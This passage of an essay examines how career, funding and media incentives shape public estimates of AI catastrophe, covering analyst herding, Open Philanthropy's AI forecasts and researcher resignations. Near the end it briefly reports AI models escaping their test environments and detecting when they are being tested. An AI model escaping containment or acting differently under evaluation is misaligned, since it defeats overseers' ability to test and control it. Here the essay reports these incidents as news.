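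Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than veterans to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, even when they were just as accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus and were slower to publish. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that boldness increased with experience, employer size and past accuracy. The link with past accuracy suggests that career risk doesn't fully explain boldness, since some bold analysts had good reason to be confident.

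The direction of a forecast can also affect how it is rewarded. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. When an analyst's own firm was selling the stock to investors, career success depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. An AI company that is about to sell its shares may likewise prefer its staff to sound optimistic, unless it thinks alarming forecasts are good marketing.

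### When a correct call is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that an extreme forecast that comes true can be evidence of poor judgment, even though it looks like proof of insight. Extreme events are rare, so a person who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to a single striking signal predict them often. These people therefore make up a large share of those who get one right.

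Suppose there are twenty kinds of disaster, each with a 2% chance of happening in any year. A thousand people predict a disaster every year, each picking the kind at random. Another thousand predict one only when they have strong evidence. When a disaster strikes, about 50 of the guessers will have predicted it. If ten of the careful people had strong evidence that it was coming, 60 people can claim to have predicted it, and 50 of them (83%) were guessing, even though guessers make up only half of the whole group. The guessers' next predictions still have a 2% chance of coming true.

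Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on three years of the Wall Street Journal's interest-rate and inflation forecasts. Denrell said in an interview reprinted as *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record "by far". Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* cites Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to foresee a bout of high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a California company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

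The study covers only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A critic on the finance site Daily Speculations objected to this and asked why it had not used more data. The period ended well before the 2008 financial crisis, and people who predict extremes might have done better in a sample that included a crisis. Denrell also attributes extreme predictions largely to personality, at least in the laboratory, but the newspaper survey rewarded its winners with publicity, so competition for that publicity could have produced the same pattern.

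Judging forecasts only after a disaster can make this worse, because it tends to reward people who always predict one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecaster with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of that forecaster's predictions. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all the outcomes (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of them (1.16 against 1.35).

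If an AI disaster happens and people survive it, the press will look for those who predicted it, and will find both careful researchers and people who had predicted disaster every year. In years without a disaster, the people who said it wouldn't happen look good instead. Someone who says each year that a particular disaster won't happen is right 98% of the time in the example above, without knowing any more than the guessers do. The remedy in both cases is to count a forecaster's wrong predictions as well as the right ones.

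### Whether listeners want certainty

Experiments on advice suggest that people don't always demand certainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose, most leaned toward the adviser who had included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, using the word "probably" somewhat lowered approval of otherwise confident advisers.

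In all but one of their later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people followed numerical advice at least slightly more often when it came with a confidence interval. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation leaves little room for doubt.

On this evidence, an expert can state an uncertain number confidently without losing credibility. Hinton's "10% to 20%" should therefore not harm his credibility, though calling such figures a wild guess might.

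But participants in these studies already had an adviser and wanted a good forecast. Most people hear about AI risk from whoever an editor, producer or recommendation algorithm picks, and those choices depend on what will hold an audience. So listeners may well prefer measured experts to extreme ones and still hear mostly from extreme ones.

### When no outcome ever arrives

In the contest model, the need to be right limits exaggeration. The forecaster with a signal of 6% stops at 4.5%, because going further would lower the chance of winning by too much. If the outcome never arrives, that limit disappears, and forecasters have only the wish to stand out from the crowd.

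Laster and colleagues propose what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the desktop card index that journalists once used. A reporter who wants the case for a boom or a slump looks up someone known for predicting one. Such forecasters get publicity for being extreme "whether or not they ultimately prove correct", and they have a reason to stay on the same side year after year, because reporters call them to hear that view.

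The result changes if the 1,000 forecasters still all believe 10% but their rewards no longer depend on the outcome. Suppose a television program instead invites two guests, one who thinks AI will kill everyone and one who thinks the idea is absurd, and picks each at random from the forecasters with the highest or lowest published estimates. If the two invitations are equally valuable, 500 forecasters end up saying 0% and 500 say 100%. The average published estimate is then 50%, and it would be the same if they all privately believed 1% or 60%. If the program wanted three reassuring guests for every alarming one, the average would be 25%. The average now depends on the mix of guests the producer wants, and no longer matches the forecasters' beliefs as it did when they competed over an outcome.

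This applies equally to alarming and reassuring forecasts. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Yann LeCun's figure of below 0.01% are each about one chance in ten thousand from opposite certainties, and both are easy to quote and hard to confuse with anyone else's. However, an audience that already takes survival for granted will hardly notice a very low number. LeCun's is news because the two people he shared the Turing Award with both warn of catastrophe.

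Both men may be stating their honest beliefs. If the press calls the people with the highest and lowest estimates, the public will hear the same lopsided selection even when nobody exaggerates. An observer who sees only the published numbers can't tell whether the press selected extreme forecasters or the forecasters exaggerated strategically.

Extreme forecasts, whether high or low, are easier to make for people whose income doesn't depend on their colleagues' approval. A tenured professor keeps the job whatever number he or she gives. A famous scientist can survive a bad forecast, as Hinton did after his prediction about radiologists, and Lamont's consultants gained more clients from a hit than they lost from a miss. Outsiders who live on book sales, subscriptions or donations are in much the same position as the independent forecasters in the *Blue Chip* survey. They need attention and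 have little professional standing to lose.

A researcher two years into a first job at an AI company or a university has no such protection. If AI employers behave like the brokerages that Hong and colleagues studied, a junior researcher who privately believes the probability is 60% and another who believes it is 0.01% would both be wise to say something near 5% at work. Their most senior colleagues can say what they think, and may get more invitations if they give a more extreme number than they believe.

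## Whether funding follows the estimate

A large funder can pressure a whole field the way an employer pressures junior staff. For years most of the money for AI safety came through one organization, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers, and it mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* credited it with $20 billion, "probably the majority of money in the field". If funders reward people for stating particular probabilities of catastrophe, the effect should be easiest to find at Open Philanthropy.

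In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its grants before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He posted the accusation on two forums in December 2025 and asked insiders to refute it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought money from Open Philanthropy, and he argues that AI far more capable than people will kill everyone if anyone builds it.

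### The accusation

Yudkowsky complains that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford settled on a median forecast of 30 years or more until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. He says they also settled on a 10% chance or less that AGI ruins the world, then put their money and prestige behind both figures at the expense of better ones.

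For the timeline, he cites a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the funder. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with brains and evolution, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. For the risk, he cites a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, who estimated it at about 5%. Carlsmith split the catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities, a method Yudkowsky thinks produces low answers almost automatically. Six stages at 60% each multiply to about 5%, while six at 80% give 26%, so modestly understating every stage can cut the result to about a fifth.

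His only direct evidence about money is his recollection of what Open Philanthropy staff told him in person: that the two reports represented the funder's view, that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on that view, and that MIRI should address those premises. If he recalls this accurately, the staff came close to stating a condition for funding, but he names no one and gives no date.

He also said he would change his mind if shown that, before ChatGPT's release, people with shorter timelines and higher estimates had controlled substantial sums or the funder had promoted their views. Tolerance of internal dissent would not count, nor would public remarks conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

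### What insiders conceded and denied

The most detailed replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* were posted under its copy on the forum LessWrong, and in several of them the commenters partly agreed with the criticism. Rohin Shah, who used to work at an academic AI safety center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that it was fair to attribute to the organization, as of around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and an estimate of about a 10% chance of ruin. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, restated his 2021 view that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. His median was ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who dissented tended to expect longer timelines. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031.

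The record is less favorable to Yudkowsky on ruin. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Buck Shlegeris thought Carlsmith's paper was "silly" at the time, and believes most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants had higher estimates than Carlsmith's. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that since 2010 his own impression has been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He added that his view is more agnostic after weighing other people's opinions.

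The main defense is that the estimates did not determine the grants. Shlegeris believes that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at futures with more than 10% risk and timelines shorter than 30 years, because staff thought they could do most to change those futures. Suppose a funder gives AGI within 15 years a 20% chance, but thinks a dollar does five times as much good if that happens. The short timeline then accounts for 1.0 unit of expected benefit (0.2 × 5) and longer timelines for 0.8. This funder would still aim most of its money at early AGI, and its grant list would look much like that of a funder who expected AGI soon.

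Karnofsky made a similar point using the example of a stock trader, who has to decide whether to buy and how to hedge without working out the full range of future prices. He says he spent a lot of time asking what the organization should do if it had ten, five or three years. In 2016 he wrote that he would have given AI a lower priority if he had put the chance of AGI within 20 years below 10%.

This is a good answer for technical research but a weaker one for public warnings. A funder who thinks the risk is 10% can still support research on how to control AI, but a campaign to tell the world that the risk is 90% would need that funder to support a claim it disagrees with. Shah said he knew nothing about the funder's willingness to pay for such campaigns, and recalled few that were ready for funding in 2020. Yudkowsky replied that the defense missed his point. He thinks that when a funder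 tells applicants that AI is probably far off and survivable, but that the funder would like some papers just in case, the resulting papers do more harm than good.

Yudkowsky's charge also covered "Oxford EA", where it was weaker. William MacAskill, a leading figure in the Oxford group, admitted that his own timelines had been wrong but said that the philosopher Toby Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years. Ord then produced records of an exercise he had run that year with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people independently drew their probability curves for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people, including Ord), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's published estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, right at Yudkowsky's limit. The exercise shows that shorter timelines were common in Oxford, but not that the people who held them controlled any of Open Philanthropy's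 money, which is what Yudkowsky had asked about.

Others objected to the word "bad". The commenter titotal pointed out that neither AGI nor ruin has happened yet, so nobody can score the estimates. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra was forecasting something more demanding than Yudkowsky's summary suggests: AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. He added that his own median date for this is still around 2045. A LessWrong commenter scrutinized Yudkowsky's own forecasting, citing an even-odds bet he made in 2017, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030.

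### Keeping the number quiet

Grantees can tailor their statements to a funder only if they know what it believes. Shah once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person declined to answer so that grantees would not overfit to it. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's memory of being told which premises to address, though different staff could easily have acted differently. Withholding views in conversation also achieves little once an organization has published a median of 2050. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw both reports as earnest attempts to reason in public, but allowed that it was somewhat confounding for the work to come from a big funder. Karnofsky had insisted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he saw Cotra's framework as a tool for informing timelines, but applicants may still have treated it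 as the official answer.

The published median may also have been longer than what people close to the funder believed. One LessWrong commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy because they feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to get into rather than dangerous. MacAskill also remembers that close advisers to the funder's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years, and that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report predicted.

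To outsiders, this kind of silence looks just like shading. The advisers were reportedly worried about starting a race, not about looking foolish, but the effect on applicants would have been the same. Anyone who adjusted to the public timeline was relying on an estimate that some insiders privately thought too long.

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that pointed to shorter AI timelines. A contributor to the report said that the basic model existed by December 2021, that the text was nearly final before ChatGPT, and that the year in between was spent on feedback and checks. This account counters the suspicion that the funder held the report back because of its conclusion.

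### Prizes for disagreeing

In 2023 the funder paid people to challenge its views, and Yudkowsky cites the results as further evidence. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six prizes totaling $225,000. The winning titles include *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament whose generalist forecasters had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. Yudkowsky says he could have predicted that every dollar would go to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk.

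In the comments under Open Philanthropy's announcement, Jason Schukraft said the judges wanted the best challenges to their own worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more skeptical than they were. He also said the entries had not moved the judges much. But the judges' own estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, assuming AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so entries arguing for a much higher probability could also have challenged them. If strong entries had been equally likely to come from either side, skeptical entries would have won all six prizes only about once in 64 contests. If 80% of the strong entries were skeptical, that would happen about a quarter of the time. Nobody has published the actual share. At least one entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, argued for shorter timelines than Cotra's, and it won nothing.

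The contest also took place after ChatGPT's release, outside the period Yudkowsky was complaining about. The funder paid for estimates below its own, which doesn't fit a simple story in which money buys agreement.

The tournament raises the same difficulty. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about world affairs, expected much less from AI than the funder did. They predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, when Cotra had already forecast $1 billion for 2025. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, which ended in October 2022, but that December it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. Yudkowsky suggested that the forecasters might have sensed which direction of disagreement the funder secretly wanted. Another commenter replied that one could as easily argue that a funder would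 like superforecasters to be more extreme than itself, so that it looked moderate. Yudkowsky's theory is hard to test if both agreement and disagreement count in its favor. He did concede that the forecasters may simply have been honest and wrong. Jacob Steinhardt added that Open Philanthropy had paid for forecasts he commissioned from a different group, and those also underestimated progress.

### Money for alarm, money for calm

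People outside the field usually make the opposite accusation. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, describes "Panic-as-a-Business", in which people sell warnings of the apocalypse for a living. Her main examples include Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, which organized an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The institute started in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk, and Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of its 4 million euros in funding in 2021.

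Yudkowsky has been accused of profiting from his high estimate, and he has complained that the largest safety funder penalized him for it. Both can be true, because the field has more than one donor. A LessWrong commenter, citing Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI, said the funder could have justified anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure for signaling reasons. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the funder feared for its own credibility.

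| Payment | Amount | Recipient's position |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI | $0.5 million, from a range up to $1.5 million | Far higher estimate than the funder's |
| Worldview essay prizes, 2023 | $225,000 | Lower than the judges' |
| Forecasting Research Institute, prize and grants | $75,000 and $6.3 million | Published forecasts lower than the funder's |
| Musk Foundation to Future of Life Institute, 2021 | €3.5 million | Alarmed, like the donor |

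None of these payments is evidence that money changed anyone's estimate. Musk had called AI "summoning the demon", and a donor who is alarmed about AI will naturally support an institute that shares the concern. MIRI apparently lost up to a million dollars because of its reputation among academics, but it did not lower its estimate to get the money back.

The accusation that industry and political money rewards low estimates is based mostly on motive, since a slowdown would reduce sales for chipmakers and AI companies. But a company that opposes regulation needs people who also oppose it, and some of them may privately think the risk is 20%. Weiss-Blatt and O'Connell both think the industry also gains from alarm.

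The clearest recent condition on funding is political. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said other donors were willing to fund this work, but good proposals were scarce. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz also makes a grant less likely. Either preference could count against an applicant, whatever probability of catastrophe they state.

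### Telling incentive from selection

Yudkowsky attributes the pattern to a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", and doesn't estimate how much each contributes. In a hypothetical example, 100 people apply for 20 grants from a funder that puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%. Half the applicants believe 5% and half believe 50%. If the money works as an incentive, those who believe 50% write 5% on their applications. If the funder selects for agreement, applicants all state their real estimates and the grants go to 20 people who already believed 5%. Or everyone, including the funder, may have read the same persuasive report and come to believe 5%. In all three cases the public sees 20 funded researchers who say 5%.

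Better data could separate these cases:

| What to compare | Incentive | Selection | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's stated estimate before and after seeking money | Moves toward the funder's | Stays put | Moves, as it does for people who never applied |
| Named and anonymous answers | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| Funded and rejected applicants' estimates | Similar | Differ | Similar |

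A funder could test whether it favors certain estimates by sending reviewers proposals that differ only in the author's stated probability of catastrophe. Outsiders could look for times when a funder's preferred answer changed but the evidence didn't, such as when a new head of AI grants arrived, and check whether grantees' estimates changed too. Karnofsky's oversight ended in 2022, but ChatGPT came out the same year, so any later shift in grantees' estimates could be a response to either.

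The evidence is mixed. Superforecasters gave low estimates, apparently without safety grants to protect. Karnofsky's move to much shorter timelines suggests that evidence can change a funder's views too. Neither case rules out pressure on a young researcher whose next salary depends on one organization. Ord's exercise comes closest to providing the data that would settle the question, because eight people recorded their beliefs as curves without seeing one another's answers. Comparing those curves with what the same people said in public and in grant applications in 2017 would give a first measure of the gap between what they believed and what they said.

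## What public warnings and dismissals cost and bring in jobs, press and politics

Since 2023, several researchers have left leading AI companies while warning about what the companies were building. Some gave up money to do it, and most had good options afterward. One resignation post got more than a hundred times as many views as another. People who think the danger is small rarely resign over that view, so their rewards and penalties are harder to see.

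### What the people who left gave up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risk. He was 75 and already eminent, so he had little to lose by leaving. Press coverage of his departure made him the best-known critic of a technology he had helped create. His Nobel Prize the next year was for much older research, not for his warning, though it probably makes journalists more willing to report what he says.

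Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares, so he lost nothing. He then founded AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* made him far better known than his job at OpenAI had.

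Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post had 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic hired Leike within weeks to do similar work, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies, lists him as a signer from Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over safety, and by September investors had put $1 billion into his new company. Researchers this senior risk little in their careers by leaving an AI company over safety, because other companies want to hire them or investors want to fund them.

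Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, and warned that "the world is in peril". His post got about 1 million views in 48 hours. The news report *'World in peril'* describes the post as reflective and poetic, drawing on Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and covering dangers beyond AI. Sharma said he hoped to study poetry, so he seems to have left the field as well as his job.

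Jacob Coxon, 27, was much more junior and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On September 8, 2026, he announced in seven posts that he had quit Anthropic, and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been there four months, and employees must stay six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

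Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. By September 13 they had 169 million, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day and interviews with Time and Wired. Some of the attention was mocking. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", and *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) suggested reading his starkest sentence aloud by a campfire with a flashlight under the chin. But Pearl also thought Coxon would have more career choices than a week earlier. Coxon was considering independent commentary in the style of *AI 2027*, or a job with an auditor or regulator.

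He also gained political influence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on October 5 that the speaker of the New York City Council had asked Coxon to testify that day alongside representatives of large AI companies, an invitation few 27-year-old engineers get while still in their jobs.

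### Warning with the employer's approval

Six weeks before Coxon quit, a much larger group had issued a warning with almost no penalty. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it was released on July 28, 2026, and later 1,171. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown or give a probability of catastrophe.

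An employee whose chief executive has signed a letter risks little by signing it too, and may even look odd for not signing. The letter has more than a thousand names on it, so no signer will have to defend it alone if it turns out to be wrong. A few signers went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and must slow down to survive. The letter shows that staff could say such things publicly in July 2026, but a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer was.

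Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while working at Anthropic, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. An estimate that the general public would consider high is evidently close to the expected answer among Anthropic's safety staff, so stating one there takes less courage than outsiders might suppose.

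Although OpenAI endorsed the letter, it remained unclear what its own staff could safely do. In October the company fired three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns or working with independent experts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the company denied retaliating and said an internal investigation had found violations involving sensitive information. The researchers dispute the circumstances. Neither account involves a penalty for stating a particular probability, but colleagues who can't tell which account is right may still become more cautious.

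### Why one resignation reached so many people

Leike accused one company of putting products ahead of safety, while Coxon said that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, so Lichtenberg overstates the similarity when he calls their posts "nearly identical". Coxon's claim is more frightening, which may explain some of the difference in reach. The counts are also rough. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, but one person can account for several views.

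Support from colleagues probably helped the story spread. Hubinger's reply confirmed the most alarming claim from inside the company, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. But these endorsements came after the posts, so they can explain why the story grew, not why it started. The same is true of the politicians, who were at least partly reacting to a story that was already huge. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, so a major newspaper covered the story from the start.

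Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is public anger about data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Pollsters hardly tracked the subject when Leike resigned. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity bills. In the first quarter of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them.

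This doesn't fit all the cases. Sharma resigned in February 2026, just as opinion was turning against data centers, and got far fewer views than Leike had two years earlier. His meandering letter may explain that, but if so, the wording mattered at least as much as the public mood. Coxon credits timing, and points to recent incidents in which AI models escaped from the closed environments where companies test them. The cases are too few and too different to tell how much each cause contributed. An hourly count of views before and after Hubinger's reply would at least show whether the endorsement mattered.

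Chance may also have played a large part, because attention attracts more attention. Kuran and Sunstein trace the availability cascade to a common mental shortcut, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When a warning spreads, people who know little about the subject take other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but stay silent or join in to win approval. Each new statement makes the danger easier to recall and so convinces more people. Reassurance can spread in the same way.

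Such agreement may rest on very little evidence, as a simple example shows. Suppose people say in turn whether a danger is serious. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, hears all the earlier answers, and goes with the hunch when the evidence is tied. If the first two people agree, the third should join them even with a contrary hunch, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, so even a million people's agreement may rest on two hunches. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Each new pair has a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, so the crowd ends up agreeing on the wrong answer one time in five.

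Most of the people behind Coxon's 169 million views had no information of their own to add, so those views are not 28 times as much evidence as Leike's 6.1 million.

### What low estimates bring

People who dismiss the danger also gain readers, jobs and investors. Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm, has tens of thousands of subscribers to his newsletter attacking the AI industry's claims. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned their skeptical newsletter into a book, *AI Snake Oil*, and Time put both on its 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. These writers mostly criticize exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and many of their readers probably don't care what they think about extinction.

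Some audiences expect speakers to dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. Wennerberg attended a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline". When Wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction and people opposed to data centers have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Anyone there who thought catastrophe was likely would have had a good reason to keep quiet about it.

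The clearest case in government is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose in December 2024 to lead White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks later claimed that events had refuted the warnings. He had raised money for Trump's campaign, which may have mattered more than his views on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen published an essay in 2023 comparing believers in AI doom to a cult, and two years later his firm helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Politicians who vote against such rules can hope for some of that money, whether or not they privately share Andreessen's view.

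Skeptics are ridiculed when AI improves. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly, and critics circulated a clip of his remark. Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was "hitting a wall". Weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly mocked the confidence of "mediocre" deep-learning skeptics. LeCun and Marcus had made claims about what AI could do, not about catastrophe, but audiences use the first kind of claim to judge the second, as they do with Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

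Neither man has lost his platform because of the ridicule. LeCun has since found investors for his own company, and reporters still ask both men for comment. A less famous skeptic inside an AI company might suffer more professionally, but outsiders would rarely hear about it. Someone with a low estimate who is happy at work doesn't resign, and being passed over for a promotion leaves no public record.

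### Whether warnings are advertising

In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked whether this was hype to attract investment. The reasoning is that a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers will pay for that power. Marx makes the same charge.

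If that is right, several things should follow:

| If warnings are advertising | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI investments gain value after warnings | AI stocks fell during the September warnings |
| Sellers of AI promote the warnings | Altman, Amodei and Musk did, but Jensen Huang called such predictions hurtful |
| Warnings avoid demands that would reduce sales | The July letter asked for no immediate slowdown, but the executives did in September |
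| People stop warning when they no longer profit | Hinton and Coxon warned after leaving |

Lennard acknowledges that stocks fell, but this is weak evidence against the charge, since prices fall for many reasons and a few days is too short a test. The July letter fits the charge better because it let companies appear responsible without giving anything up. A government scheme to pace the whole industry might also protect today's leaders from new competitors. Amodei's response to Coxon fits the charge too, because he agreed with most of the criticism and published a plan to keep building.

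The resignations are the hardest to reconcile with the charge that warnings are marketing. Coxon left two months before he would have owned shares that successful marketing could have made more valuable. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth for the right to criticize OpenAI. A defender of the charge could reply that such people are sincere and that companies profit from their sincerity anyway. That is possible, but it concerns who benefits from a warning, not why the person gave it.

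Lennard's main argument is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harm AI already does. She says it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. If she is right, warnings about extinction should draw attention away from those issues. Lichtenberg's account suggests instead that anger about data centers helped Coxon find an audience. Polls on data centers from before and after September 8 could help to decide between the two accounts.

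### What a costly warning proves

Giving up money makes a warning more believable because people who don't mean it are less willing to make that sacrifice. Suppose 1,000 employees think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and another 1,000 don't but would enjoy the attention a warning brings. If warning is free, all 2,000 might do it, and a listener could be only 50% confident that a given warning was sincere. If it costs a year's pay, perhaps 50 of the sincere employees and 5 of the others would still do it, and the listener could be 91% confident (50 out of 55).

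How strongly a sacrifice suggests sincerity depends on how much the person expected to lose, minus what they expected to gain. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he had good reason to expect to lose them, so his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said. Coxon gave up four months' progress toward owning Anthropic shares and became famous. He probably didn't expect so much fame, since Sharma's post had reached only about a million views, but he had arranged newspaper coverage and must have hoped for some attention. His fame also makes the next resignation less convincing, because anyone who quits now knows how much attention is possible.

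Sincerity still doesn't make a belief accurate, since the 50 sincere employees in the example would have quit whatever the true probability of catastrophe was. An insider's sincere belief can be useful evidence if it rests on something outsiders don't know. But Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders think, and others had already described the behavior that worried him, such as models detecting when they are being tested.

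People with low estimates have no obvious way to make the same sacrifice. A researcher who thinks the danger is negligible and stays in a well-paid job at an AI company behaves the same way as one who is worried but wants the money. The nearest equivalent would be giving up a salary at a well-funded AI safety organization after concluding that the risk was tiny. That resignation would deserve as much credit for sincerity as Coxon's, but it would be unlikely to get 169 million views.

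## Who pays when an alarm or a reassurance proves wrong

The researchers who resigned in protest suffered losses, or expected to, before anyone knew whether they were right. Other losses come only once the outcome is known, and they are usually smaller for people who were wrong along with many others. John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) presents it as worldly wisdom that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

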